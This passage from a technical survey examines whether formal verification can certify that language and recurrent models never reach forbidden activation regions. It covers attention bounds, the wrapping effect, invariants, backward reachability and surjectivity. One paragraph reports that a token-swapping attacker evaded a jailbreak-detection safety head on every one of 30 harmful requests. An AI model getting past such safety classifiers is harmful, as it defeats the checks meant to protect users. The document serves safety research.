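Suppose that a head reads an even number of tokens with equal scores, and that half of them have value 0 and half have value 1. The output is 0.5. Now let every score move by up to 0.5 in either direction. The output is lowest when the scores of the zeros rise and the scores of the ones fall:

(n/2) e^(−0.5) / ((n/2) e^(−0.5) + (n/2) e^(0.5)) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269

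The *n* cancels, so the worst case is the same for two tokens and for two million.

It does not cancel when a head relies on a single token. Suppose that one score stays above all the others by at least a margin γ, whatever the permitted movements. Ataei's analysis implies that the other tokens together can take at most this share of the weight:

(n − 1) e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−γ))

If the leading token's attention score exceeds every other token's by a margin of 5, the other tokens can together take up to 6% of the attention weight in a context of 10 tokens and up to 87% in a context of 1,000. To guarantee the leading token 90% of the weight, the margin must be at least 4.4 with 10 tokens, 9.1 with 1,000 and 16 with a million. Such margins seem to be rare even in short texts. Ataei examined 6,480 combinations of head, prompt, position and permitted movement in GPT-2-small, and only two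 had a token that provably dominated all the others.

### Tests at different lengths

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their exact softmax solver on synthetic attention problems with up to 128 tokens, using 600 problems at each length and a perturbation radius of 0.02. A problem counts as certified if the lower bound on its margin is positive. The last column, derived from their reported gaps, gives the average margin left under the most damaging attack they found.

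| Tokens | Certified | Mean lower bound on the margin | Mean margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | −0.202 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 5.3% | −0.337 | 0.161 |
| 16 | 0.7% | −0.428 | 0.093 |
| 32 | 0% | −0.466 | 0.066 |
| 64 | 0% | −0.509 | 0.031 |
| 128 | 0% | −0.532 | 0.011 |

The certified share falls sharply as the context grows, but the lower bound levels off, dropping by 0.135 between 4 and 8 tokens and by only 0.023 between 64 and 128. About three quarters of the bound's total drop comes from the margin under attack, which shrank by 0.244. The rest comes from looser bounds, as the gap between the bound and the attack widened from 0.456 to 0.543. So the problems themselves became harder with length, probably because a head that averages more random values leaves a smaller margin. Trained heads reading real text may behave differently.

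Rezazadeh and Davoodi found the opposite in trained image models. For the same change per pixel, their verifier certified a larger share of images cut into 49 patches than of images cut into 16. At least part of the reason is that cutting an image more finely gives each token a smaller budget. A patch in the 16-patch model has 49 pixels, so a change of 0.03 per pixel can move it by 0.03 × √49 = 0.21. A patch in the 49-patch model has 16 pixels and can move by only 0.12. A longer text, by contrast, adds tokens that each have a full budget.

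Ataei's GPT-2 results are weak evidence that the bounds loosen somewhat as the context grows. When every token could move by 1%, the second-order certificate's median error was 0.098 of the output's range at the fifth token and 0.135 over the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens together. Later positions also contain different words, so length may not be the only cause.

### Layers multiply the bounds

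Depth is a more serious problem than length. Lipschitz constants obey a simple rule, which Kim and colleagues use for ordinary networks:

Lip(g ∘ h) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(h)

Here g ∘ h means applying *h* first and then *g*. If each of GPT-2-small's 12 layers at most doubles a change, the whole model amplifies it by a factor of at most 2¹² = 4,096.

The bound from the whole-sequence constant becomes very large when a long context is combined with many layers. A factor of √n in each of 12 layers gives n⁶, or about 10¹⁸ for 1,024 tokens. Even the n^(1/4) measured on real text gives n³, or about 10⁹. Per-token budgets remove these powers of *n*, but the other factors remain. If ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and each layer has one head, the attention step contributes a factor of 201, and adding its output to the original vector makes it 202. Twelve such steps allow an amplification of about 5 × 10²⁷, without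 counting normalisation or the feed-forward networks. The bound is vacuous, because normalisation confines the vectors to a fixed radius and no real change could be that large.

A product of Lipschitz constants can also be a very loose bound. Suppose that one layer doubles a vector's first coordinate and halves its second, and that the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. Linear bound propagation tracks each coordinate, so it would account for the cancellation. This helps explain why the certified radii reported by Shi and colleagues shrank far more slowly with depth under linear bounds than under intervals.

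### Time and memory

In one pass over n tokens, each attention head scores every token against itself and all earlier tokens, producing n(n + 1) / 2 scores. With a full window of 1,024 tokens, the 144 heads of GPT-2-small compute 75.6 million scores. An interval for each score takes two numbers, so the intervals are easily stored.

Linear bounds take far more memory. If every token can change, a score at position *i* depends on *i* embeddings of 768 numbers, and each number needs one coefficient in the lower bound and another in the upper bound. Over all the scores, that is about 79 trillion coefficients, or 317 terabytes at four bytes each. A verifier can work in batches and keep only the resulting intervals, but it still has to compute the coefficients, and their number grows with the cube of *n*, so doubling the context multiplies it by eight.

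The softmax adds little to the computation time. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's solver sorts one list per token, so the work for a whole pass over *n* tokens grows as *n*² log *n*. They estimate that sorting took 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds spent per image in an image model with one complete transformer layer. Bounding the scores, the values and the rest of the network took 1.01 seconds.

Ataei's second-order certificate becomes slow much sooner. Its time per run rises from 22 seconds at the fifth token to 382 at the thirteenth, which is close to cubic growth. If that trend continued, a single bound for the last token in GPT-2-small's window would take nearly six years. The first-order certificate handles a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals and the range of each value are known. It is fast because it ignores the link between a token's score and its value, which also makes it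 less precise.

All these experiments used short inputs by current standards: 13 tokens for the second-order certificate, 100 for the measurements on real text and 128 for the synthetic problems. Meyer and colleagues cite work from 2024 that extended a language model's context window beyond two million tokens, which is more than 15,000 times as long as the longest synthetic problem. At two million tokens, a single head computes about two trillion scores, and storing one interval for each would take 16 terabytes.

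## What happens when each output becomes the next input?

When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the next input. Any points in the verifier's set of activations that the model can't actually reach also feed into the verifier's calculation for the next step. This feedback is easiest to study in recurrent networks, which carry information between steps in a state of fixed size.

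### One copy of the network per step

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a small example with one neuron that remembers its previous value:

v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1} + x_t), with v₀ = 0

Suppose every input x_t lies between −3 and 3, and *v* must stay below 16 for five steps. The verifier can unroll the network into an ordinary one by making five copies and feeding the neuron's value in each copy into the next. The unrolled network computes exactly the same function, so any verifier for ordinary networks can analyse it. Intervals are enough here because each step adds at most 3, so *v* can't exceed 15.

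The unrolled network grows with the number of steps, and worst-case verification time grows exponentially with its size. In a test on a small network with 180 steps, a verifier that relied on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. A proof by unrolling also covers only the steps that the verifier unrolled.

### The wrapping effect

A verifier can avoid the copies by working one step at a time. It computes the reachable set after one step, encloses it in a simple shape, and starts the next step from that shape. This can fail badly even for a simple linear system. Take a map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9:

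x_{t+1} = A x_t, where A has the rows (0.636, −0.636) and (0.636, 0.636)

The initial set is an upright square that extends 1 in each direction from the origin. After one step, the true set is a square 0.9 times the size, standing on its corner. The smallest upright box around it extends 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 in each direction. If the verifier continues from this box, the box grows by another factor of 1.27 at every step.

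| Steps | Size of the true set | Size of the redrawn box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.2 |

After ten steps, the true square is upright again and 0.35 times its original size, while the box is eleven times its original size. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) describes a case without shrinking, in which a square of width 0.1 returns to its starting position after eight turns while the box around it grows to a width of 1.6.

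Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, explains when this happens. The long-run behaviour of a linear system depends on the spectral radius of its matrix *A*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If this is below 1, the system settles down. The widths of the boxes depend instead on the spectral radius of |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of *A*'s entries. In the rotation example, the spectral radius is 0.9 for *A* and 1.27 for |A|. Revol's own example is a signal filter whose output settles near 14, with spectral radii of 0.95 for *A* and 2.21 for |A|. The interval for the output is 0.1 wide at the start, 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ wide after a hundred.

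There are several remedies for linear systems. Lohner's method chooses new axes at every step, so that the box turns with the set. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* tested a method of this type on the rotating square and needed 85 small boxes to cover the set throughout a full turn. When the method propagated upright boxes instead, the number kept rising. Revol also tests redrawing the box less often. In the example with the factor of 0.9, two steps make a quarter turn, which leaves an upright square upright, so redrawing the box every second step gives the exact answer.

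Zonotopes also avoid the wrapping effect, because their image under a linear map can be computed exactly. But a neural network adds generators at every step, and tools often merge the small ones by enclosing them in a box. *RAZeR* (2026) points out that doing this repeatedly brings the wrapping effect back.

### A certificate for state-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks whose state changes by a linear rule. Some recent language models, such as Mamba, use a more flexible version in which the rule also depends on the input. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies them as safety heads, small classifiers that read a prompt's token embeddings and flag harmful requests. The proofs cover a linear classifier with state x_t and score s_t:

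x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t

s_t = C x_t + D u_t

Here u_t is the embedding of token *t*, and each of its coordinates may move by up to δ. Let *a* be the largest row sum of |A|, *b* the largest row sum of |B|, and r_t the largest half-width of the box around the state. Then

r_t ≤ a r_{t−1} + bδ

The state starts at a known point, so r₀ = 0, and repeating the step gives a geometric series:

r_t ≤ bδ (1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1))

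If *a* is below 1, the sum never exceeds bδ / (1 − a), however long the text is. The classifier's decision is certified when every score in the resulting range is on the correct side of zero.

Thapliyal added a training penalty that pushes *a* below 1 and tested a toy classifier with eight state variables on toxic comments of up to 64 tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that the method certified.

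| Permitted change δ | With penalty (a = 0.999) | Without penalty (a = 1.091) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty clearly helps this verifier. However, Thapliyal also calls the condition a < 1 "the exact threshold between certifiable and non-certifiable classifiers", and the rotation example shows that this is wrong. The rows of |A| sum to 1.27 there, even though the system shrinks everything. If each coordinate also receives a disturbance of up to δ at every step, the disturbances can never push a coordinate more than about 12δ off course, but the redrawn box allows for 19 million δ after 64 steps. So the row-sum condition is sufficient, but its failure may be due to the box rather than the system.

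The exact threshold for boxes depends on the spectral radius of |A|, not its largest row sum. If |A| has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), its largest row sum is 2.5, but its spectral radius is 0.5, so under the same disturbances the box settles at half-widths of 10δ and 2δ. Thapliyal's argument treats the chain of boxes as exact, which holds for a single step but not for several, although the same work lists the conservatism of the certified set as a limitation. For a linear classifier, a verifier can find the exact range of the final score without chaining boxes, by writing the score as a weighted sum of all the inputs and applying the interval formula once.

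The results for long texts are hard to interpret. At δ = 0.0001, Thapliyal reports in one place that the model trained without the penalty has no certified comments by 32 tokens, and in another that 42% are still certified at 64 tokens. The table supports the second figure. In that experiment the certified share also levels off beyond 64 tokens, which wouldn't happen if the box kept growing by 9% per token. Perhaps the box grows more slowly than the row sum allows, or the comments have ended by then.

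A radius of 0.0001 is also very small, well below the average distance between the embeddings of a word and the same word with a letter missing. The proofs don't extend to the larger head that Thapliyal built to detect jailbreaks. An attacker who knew the head's weights evaded it on all 30 direct harmful requests by swapping tokens.

A logistic regression on the average of a prompt's embeddings detected harmful requests at least as well as the recurrent head. The regression is also easier to certify, although Thapliyal argues that only the recurrent head can be certified. If each coordinate of every embedding moves by at most δ, so does each coordinate of the average, and the score before the final sigmoid changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This bound is exact and does not grow with the length of the prompt.

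### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If an invariant contains every starting state and doesn't touch the forbidden region, the system is safe forever. The verifier only has to check that a single step from any state in the set stays in the set, so this is the natural way to prove safety over an unbounded horizon.

Whether a set is invariant depends on its shape. In the rotation example, the disc of radius 1 is invariant because the map only turns and shrinks it. The upright square around that disc is not invariant, because the map sends its corner (1, 1) to (0, 1.27), outside the square. With disturbances of up to δ per coordinate, a disc of radius *r* is invariant if 0.9r + √2 δ ≤ r, which requires r to be at least about 14.1δ. This bound is close to the true limit of 12δ and holds at every horizon.

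Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, and no algorithm can find a suitable one in every case. Jacoby and colleagues therefore search only for bounds that change linearly with time. For the neuron at the start of this section, the candidate invariant is that the remembered value at step *t* is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at the first step, when the memory is zero. If it holds at step *t*, the neuron's new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at the next step. The verifier can then prove that *v* stays below 16 for five steps using one copy of the network, with time as an additional input.

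Jacoby and colleagues solved the 180-step problem in 2.5 seconds with this method. They then tested it on six speaker-identification networks, each with about 220 neurons and at most eight memory units per layer. In 2,850 cases of up to 20 steps, they checked whether small changes to the input could raise the second most likely speaker above the first. They proved that this could not happen in 1,919 cases (67%) and left the rest undecided. The proved share generally fell as the number of steps rose, because the straight-line bounds keep widening while the range of the neurons' actual values usually does not. Certifying safety over an unlimited number of steps requires an invariant that doesn't depend on time, because a bound that widens forever can't do it.

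A verifier can also find such an invariant by running the analysis and checking whether each new set of states lies inside the previous one. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) verifies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the state stops changing. The verifier starts from a set S₀ and uses a sound rule to compute S₁, S₂ and so on. If S_{n+1} lies inside S_n, a true state in S_n can never leave it. To prove safety, the verifier then only has to check that none of the sets from S₀ to S_n overlaps the forbidden region.

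With redrawn boxes, the rotation example never passes this check, since every box is larger than the one before. Zonotopes are more precise, but deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so the problem probably has no efficient algorithm. Müller and colleagues use a faster check in their tool, Craft. The check merges the inner set's generators until they point in the same directions as the outer set's, then compares their lengths. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. It is sound but may fail to detect a containment.

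If the sets never contain one another, the standard remedy is to replace each set with one that encloses both the old and new sets, repeating this until it stops growing. The final set covers every step but is looser. In a two-neuron example from Müller and colleagues, it was too loose to prove the network's answer, which the method could prove without joining the sets.

Training can also make suitable bounds exist in the first place. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, review conditions on the weights of common recurrent networks that guarantee input-to-state stability:

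‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(max ‖u‖)

The first term shrinks to zero as the number of steps *k* grows, and the second depends only on the size of the inputs, so the state stays within a fixed distance of the origin for any number of steps. A penalty in training can enforce the conditions, much as in Thapliyal's work. The states within that fixed distance may still include the forbidden region.

The stability conditions also guarantee that the influence of the starting state fades, which can be a problem for language models. A model may need a name from many pages earlier, but if every step multiplies the effect of an old token by at most 0.9, less than 0.003% of that effect remains after 100 steps. Bonassi and colleagues warn that enforcing stability can produce a poor model when the system being learned doesn't have that property.

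### Branching or joining

In all these recurrent examples, the inputs come from outside the model and their range is known in advance. When a language model generates text, its state determines which tokens can come next, and the embedding of the selected token becomes the next input. A tiny change in the state can change the selected token, which makes the next input jump from one embedding to another.

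An example whose state is a single number *x* shows the difficulty. There are two tokens, with values 1 and −1. Greedy decoding picks 1 if *x* is at least zero and −1 otherwise, and the next state is half the old one plus the token's value. If *x* starts between −0.1 and 0.1, then after one step it is either between 1 and 1.05 or between −1.05 and −1. Positive states then move towards 2 and negative ones towards −2, so the system never enters a forbidden region that runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

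A verifier that branches follows the two cases separately. Each case permits only one token from then on, so the proof succeeds with two paths. A verifier that joins encloses both cases in the interval from −1.05 to 1.05, which overlaps the forbidden region. This interval also contains zero, so both tokens seem possible again at the next step, and the interval grows towards [−2, 2]. The join adds states that the system can't reach, and those states lead to tokens that the system wouldn't select.

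Branching adds little computation in this example because each path soon settles on one token. But two admissible tokens at each of 100 steps would give 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to follow one by one.

Joining branches into one enclosing set sometimes loses little precision. If sampling permits both tokens at every step and *x* starts at exactly zero, the state can take 1,024 different values after ten steps. These are spread evenly between −2 and 2 with gaps of 0.004, so every value in the enclosing interval is close to a reachable one. Joining loses much more precision when the branches stay far apart. GPT-2-small, for example, represents its vocabulary as 50,257 points in 768 dimensions, and the space between them is almost entirely empty.

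Recurrent networks make verification somewhat easier because different texts can lead to nearly the same state, and the verifier can then cover those nearby states with one small set. This doesn't work when the state records the whole text. Spieker and colleagues model the generation process with token sequences as states, so paths that split never rejoin. With a vocabulary of 53 tokens and at most 20 steps, they needed up to 2,208 states per input, even after dropping unlikely tokens. Hybrid zonotopes, which include two-valued variables, can store many separate pieces in one description, but the number of pieces still multiplies.

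A verifier could also combine the two approaches, keeping the last few tokens separate and joining the older ones. With two candidates per step, following the last ten tokens exactly takes 1,024 cases. The combination works well if old tokens matter little, but an attention head may give most of its weight to a token at the beginning. Ataei's exact method for listed token substitutions avoids the dilemma for a single head in the first layer, but not in later layers.

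### How far apart the tokens are

To join two tokens, the verifier needs a set that contains both embeddings, but existing certificates cover much smaller sets. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* let every coordinate of every embedding move by a fixed amount. According to its calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A box centred midway between two such neighbours has to reach half that distance in each direction, which is about 7 to 17 times the tested changes. Most pairs of tokens that a model might choose between are probably farther apart than the closest neighbours.

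The proofs began to fail even at these small radii. One test was whether a head in GPT-2-small's first layer always gives the most attention to the same token. For the more robust of two heads that earlier research had singled out, the method proved this on all 60 prompts with changes of 0.0005 and on 95% of them with changes of 0.001. At 0.002 the proof failed for that head, but it succeeded on 54 prompts for another pair of heads. These results concern only which token a first-layer head attends to most. A certificate for generated text has to bound the activations in every layer, with a joined set at every generated position.

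Under plain sampling, the joined set has to contain the entire vocabulary. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* illustrates how far a single convex set can extend beyond the true set. If the true set is the curve y = x² for *x* between −1 and 1, every convex set around it includes the point (0, 1), which is 0.618 away from the curve in the larger of the two coordinates. Many small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but an accuracy of 0.02 took 46,421 boxes in only two dimensions. If the verifier keeps splitting a set of token embeddings, each piece eventually contains one token, and the verifier has to follow each token as a separate branch again.

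### Invariants for a growing cache

The invariants above are sets in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes transformer language models as recurrent networks whose state has no size limit. The cache gains entries with each token, so the set of caches after one more token can't lie inside the previous set, and Craft's containment check does not apply.

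An invariant can instead describe the individual entries. For each layer, the verifier chooses one set for keys and one for values, then proves that if all existing entries lie in these sets, the new token's entries do too. Part of this proof is easy because an attention head's output is a weighted average of values. If the set of values is convex, the output lies in it for any number of tokens and any attention weights.

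Layer normalisation gives an invariant without further analysis. Before the learned scale and offset, the squares of a normalised vector's 768 numbers add up to at most 768, a fact that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses in its bounds. The numbers also have a mean of zero, so none can exceed √767, or about 27.7, in magnitude. This holds for any text, whatever its length. But the numbers typically have a magnitude of about 1, so the box defined by this limit is much larger than the region occupied by activations from real text, and a forbidden region built from harmful examples would lie inside it.

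Tighter sets for the individual entries would still allow every combination of entries, and whether a text is harmful usually depends on how its tokens combine. A useful invariant would therefore have to describe which keys and values can occur together in a cache of any length.

### What a fixed context window changes

A fixed window limits the size of the state, so containment checks make sense again, but they are still far from feasible for a model the size of GPT-2-small. Its full cache contains almost 19 million numbers, and Craft's check requires a square matrix with that many rows and columns. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would take up about 1,400 terabytes.

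The number of possible contexts also becomes finite, so *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) can treat the model as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that meaningful language uses only a small share of these contexts, because only some words can sensibly follow others. If each token had ten plausible successors, GPT-2-small would have about 10¹⁰²⁸ contexts instead of 10⁴⁸¹⁴. A certificate can use the smaller number only if the decoding rule excludes the other contexts.

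A fixed context window can remove the difference between a long horizon and an unlimited one. Suppose that the software recomputes all activations in the window at every step and that sampling permits every token. Once the model has generated *K* tokens, where *K* is the window's length, the prompt has dropped out and the window may contain any string of *K* tokens. The set of reachable windows then stops changing, so a proof that covers every text of up to *K* tokens holds forever. The verifier doesn't have to follow the generation process, only a single pass over arbitrary text, which for GPT-2-small can be 1,024 tokens long. Current bounds are vacuous for a set that large.

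If the software drops the oldest keys and values and leaves the others unchanged, the remaining entries still carry information from the dropped tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, each layer lets a hidden state depend on tokens up to 1,023 positions further back. In a 12-layer model, a hidden state can therefore depend on the last 12,277 tokens, and a proof would have to cover texts of that length.

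Other methods choose which tokens to keep. Oren and colleagues limit the cache by dropping tokens according to the attention they receive, and in some cases their method nearly matched the full model with an eighth of its cache. An important early token may then stay in the cache indefinitely, so the model's dependence on old text has no fixed limit. The rule also adds a discrete choice at every step. If it drops different tokens for different states in the verifier's set, the verifier again has to branch or join.

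## Can one work backwards from the forbidden region?

The methods so far start from the permitted prompts and carry sets of activations forward. But there are far more prompts and continuations than forbidden regions, so it may be easier to start from the forbidden region and find the states that lead into it. The preimage of a set is all the states that one step maps into that set. If the forbidden region's preimage is empty, no state leads into the region, and the verifier doesn't have to follow any continuations.

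In the earlier example, the next state is half the old one plus a token worth 1 or −1, and greedy decoding picks 1 when the state is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A forward verifier that joined the two branches could not prove that the system avoids the region from 0.3 to 0.7. Working backward from the region proves it, because no state leads there. A state of at least zero is followed by one of at least 1, and a negative state is followed by one below −1. A run that starts outside the region therefore never enters it.

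Under sampling, both tokens are possible from every state, and the preimage isn't empty. Token 1 moves states between −1.4 and −0.6 into the forbidden region, and token −1 moves states between 2.6 and 3.4 into it. One step further back, token −1 moves states between −0.8 and 0.8 into the first of these intervals. That includes every starting state between −0.1 and 0.1, so the system is unsafe. The calculation also gives the unsafe continuation, −1 followed by 1.

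A verifier can repeat this step to extend the backward reachable tube. If the tube stops growing before it includes a permitted starting state, the system is safe for any number of steps.

### One set for both directions

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute forward and backward reachable sets exactly for small recurrent networks with ReLU neurons. In their systems, one network models a machine and another controls it. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, much as in text generation, but the output is a vector rather than a token.

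They describe sets with hybrid zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each variable ε can take any value between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds variables *s* that can only be −1 or 1:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + … + g_kε_k + h₁s₁ + … + h_m s_m

A hybrid zonotope may also require its variables to satisfy linear equations, which cut parts off the set. Each choice of signs gives one convex piece, so *pyspect* (2025) describes a hybrid zonotope as a union of constrained zonotopes.

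Zhang and Xu's method is based on the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x_t is the state that x₁ leads to at step *t*. To find the forward reachable set, the verifier keeps the pairs whose first state is a permitted start and takes their later states. To find the backward reachable set, it keeps the pairs whose later state is in the target and takes their first states. With hybrid zonotopes, both operations are exact.

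In the greedy example, with first states between −2 and 2, the pairs form two line segments. One variable of each kind describes both (apart from one surplus endpoint):

(x₁, x₂) = ε(1, 0.5) + s(1, 1.5)

With s = 1, this is the segment from (0, 1) to (2, 2), and with s = −1, it is the segment from (−2, −2) to (0, −1). If x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1, x₂ must be in [−1.05, −1] or [1, 1.05], which is the correct forward set. No point on either segment has x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so the backward set is empty.

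Zhang and Xu build the pairs for a network by passing a domain of possible first states through it layer by layer. The graph of ReLU has two straight pieces, so a single two-valued variable describes it exactly. Each layer of a recurrent network reads both the layer below and its own previous value. Combining the sets for these two inputs freely would also pair values from different runs, so the method makes the sets share their variables and equations to ensure that both values come from the same first state. CROWN computes a range for each neuron's input, and the method uses these ranges to decide which neurons need a two-valued variable. A loose range can add an unnecessary variable, but the set is still exact.

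### How the two-valued variables accumulate

At each step, every neuron whose input range contains zero adds one two-valued variable, four continuous variables and three equations. Zhang and Xu avoid unrolling the network, but their description of the pairs at step *t* still grows with the number of such neurons across all earlier steps. With *m* two-valued variables, the set can have up to 2ᵐ pieces. Checking whether it is empty means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

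The user can therefore cap the number of two-valued variables. If a neuron's input ranges from α to β, the smallest triangle around its bent graph has area −αβ/2. The method ranks the undecided neurons across all layers and steps by this area, keeps the exact graph for those with the largest triangles, and uses the triangle for the rest. For example, a neuron with inputs between −1 and 1 (area 0.5) ranks above one with inputs between −0.1 and 3 (area 0.15). Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once the cap covers every undecided neuron.

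Using the triangle amounts to letting *s* take any value between −1 and 1, which can make a proof fail. In the greedy example, *s* = 0.5 and ε = −0.5 would give the pair (0, 0.5). The relaxed set then contains a step from a permitted start into the forbidden region, although the system never takes that step.

Zhang and Xu demonstrate the method on two carts with springs and dampers. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the networks have four and eight memory units. For one box of starting states, 3, 5, 6 and 9 neurons were undecided at steps two, three, four and five. The exact set at step five needs nine binary variables and has at most 512 pieces. Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and computed the starting states that reach it at step five. They report no running times.

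Forward analysis is generally recommended for safety proofs. Working backwards requires fixing a domain of initial states in advance. This domain is usually much larger than the set of permitted initial states, and a larger domain leaves more neurons undecided. Backward sets are more useful after a proof has failed, because they show which initial states cause the violation.

A language model would need far more variables. Recording which of 50,257 tokens the model picks takes at least 16 binary variables per step, or 320 for a 20-token continuation. The sets would also no longer be exact, because GELU and the products in attention are not piecewise linear.

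### Bounding a preimage

For ordinary feedforward networks, some methods enclose the preimage, which is faster than computing it exactly. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) does this with INVPROP, an algorithm that extends linear bound propagation. The target is a set of outputs *y* that satisfy linear inequalities, Hy + d ≤ 0. For a chosen direction *c*, the algorithm looks for a lower bound on c·x over all inputs *x* that the network *f* maps into the target. Each bound gives a flat boundary with the whole preimage on one side, and several boundaries together enclose it.

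Ordinary bound propagation starts from the input range, and in a backward problem this range is the entire domain, so the bounds on the inner neurons are almost vacuous. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output. It attaches a penalty γ ≥ 0 to each inequality and computes

max over γ of min over x of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d)

For inputs in the preimage, the penalty term is never positive, so every choice of γ gives a valid lower bound. Gradient ascent is then used to search for the γ that gives the tightest bound.

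The condition on the output can tighten the bounds in every earlier layer, and each tighter bound can help tighten the others. Suppose *y* = ReLU(*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, and the target is *y* ≥ 0.5. The linear upper bound *y* ≤ 0.5*x* + 0.5 implies that *x* is at least 0. Between 0 and 1, ReLU returns its input unchanged, so a second round gives *x* ≥ 0.5, which is exact. If the target is *y* ≥ 1.2, the first round requires *x* ≥ 1.4, which is outside the domain, so the preimage is empty and the target is unreachable.

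Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small controller with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, working ten steps back from an obstacle. INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage, while the best earlier method's had about 4,000 times. INVPROP took 18 seconds and the earlier method took 43. On a simulated drone with six state variables, INVPROP's enclosure had a volume of 0.000025, compared with 0.064 for the earlier method. They call this a 257-fold improvement, but dividing the reported volumes gives a factor of about 2,600.

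The paper's largest test was an object detector with 8,112 inputs and about 167,000 neurons, roughly as many as the feed-forward parts of GPT-2-small use for four or five tokens. In this test, INVPROP helped an ordinary verifier check small neighbourhoods of given images rather than mapping out a preimage, and it used the output condition only in the last two intermediate layers. The verifier proved 48 of the 116 harder cases without INVPROP and six more with it.

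One reason for this restriction is that refining the bounds of every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. Generating twenty tokens with GPT-2-small runs its 12 layers twenty times in sequence, which makes a chain of 240 layers. Refinement would therefore take 400 times as long as for one token, even if the context did not grow.

A single convex enclosure can also be far too large if the preimage has a complicated shape. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the preimage as a union of separate polytopes. It splits the domain, bounds the preimage in each part, and repeats this on the parts where the bounds are loosest. It can also compute an under-approximation, a set in which every point leads to the target. The system is safe if an over-approximation contains no permitted start, and unsafe if an under-approximation contains one.

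In one test, a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons chose among four parking spaces. An exact method took more than 3,100 seconds per space because it had to examine every combination of active and inactive neurons. PREMAP took just over a second and used three or four polytopes. Its over-approximations were 6% to 10% larger than the true preimages, compared with 4% to 8% for INVPROP, which computed them slightly faster. The largest task in the PREMAP study was recognising handwritten digits.

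None of these experiments involved attention, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformer verification "only sparingly". Xie and Alanwar's polynomial softmax rule runs forward, from a set of scores to a set of weights. Extending INVPROP to transformers seems possible, since linear bounds for attention already exist. But the extension would inherit the looseness of those bounds, and the domain would have to include the embeddings of the whole vocabulary.

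### Can the preimage be empty at all?

Better algorithms can't help if the forbidden region has a nonempty preimage. A function is surjective if every output has an input that produces it, so no target has an empty preimage. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask which parts of modern networks are surjective for almost all parameter values. "Almost all" means the exceptions have zero volume, so training is very unlikely to end at one.

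| Building block | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer feed-forward network with ReLU or GELU | No |
| Softmax attention | No |
| Either of these in a pre-normalised block | Yes |
| Retention, a form of attention without the softmax | Yes |

In the feed-forward network, a forbidden region's preimage can be empty. ReLU never returns a negative number, so if all the second-layer weights for one output are positive, that output can't fall below its constant term. No input can then reach a forbidden region where the output is below that term.

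A pre-normalised block removes such limits by normalising its input, passing it through some continuous function *f*, and adding the original input to the result:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Layer normalisation (LN) keeps vectors within a fixed distance of the origin, so f(LN(x)) can't be longer than some constant *M*. If *x* were a single number, g(x) would differ from *x* by at most *M*, so g would take arbitrarily low and high values and, because it is continuous, every value in between.

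In more dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point where it is. To reach a given output *y*, they need an *x* with

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side has norm at most ‖y‖ + M, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself, and the fixed point is the required input. The argument also works for whole sequences of vectors. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the argument covers any stack of such blocks.

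GPT-2 is built from blocks of this kind. Every point of every forbidden region between its layers is therefore the output for some sequence of input vectors, and no certificate can hold over unrestricted continuous inputs. (A final normalisation, which GPT-2 applies after its last block, does confine the vectors to a bounded surface, and a region that misses this surface has an empty preimage.)

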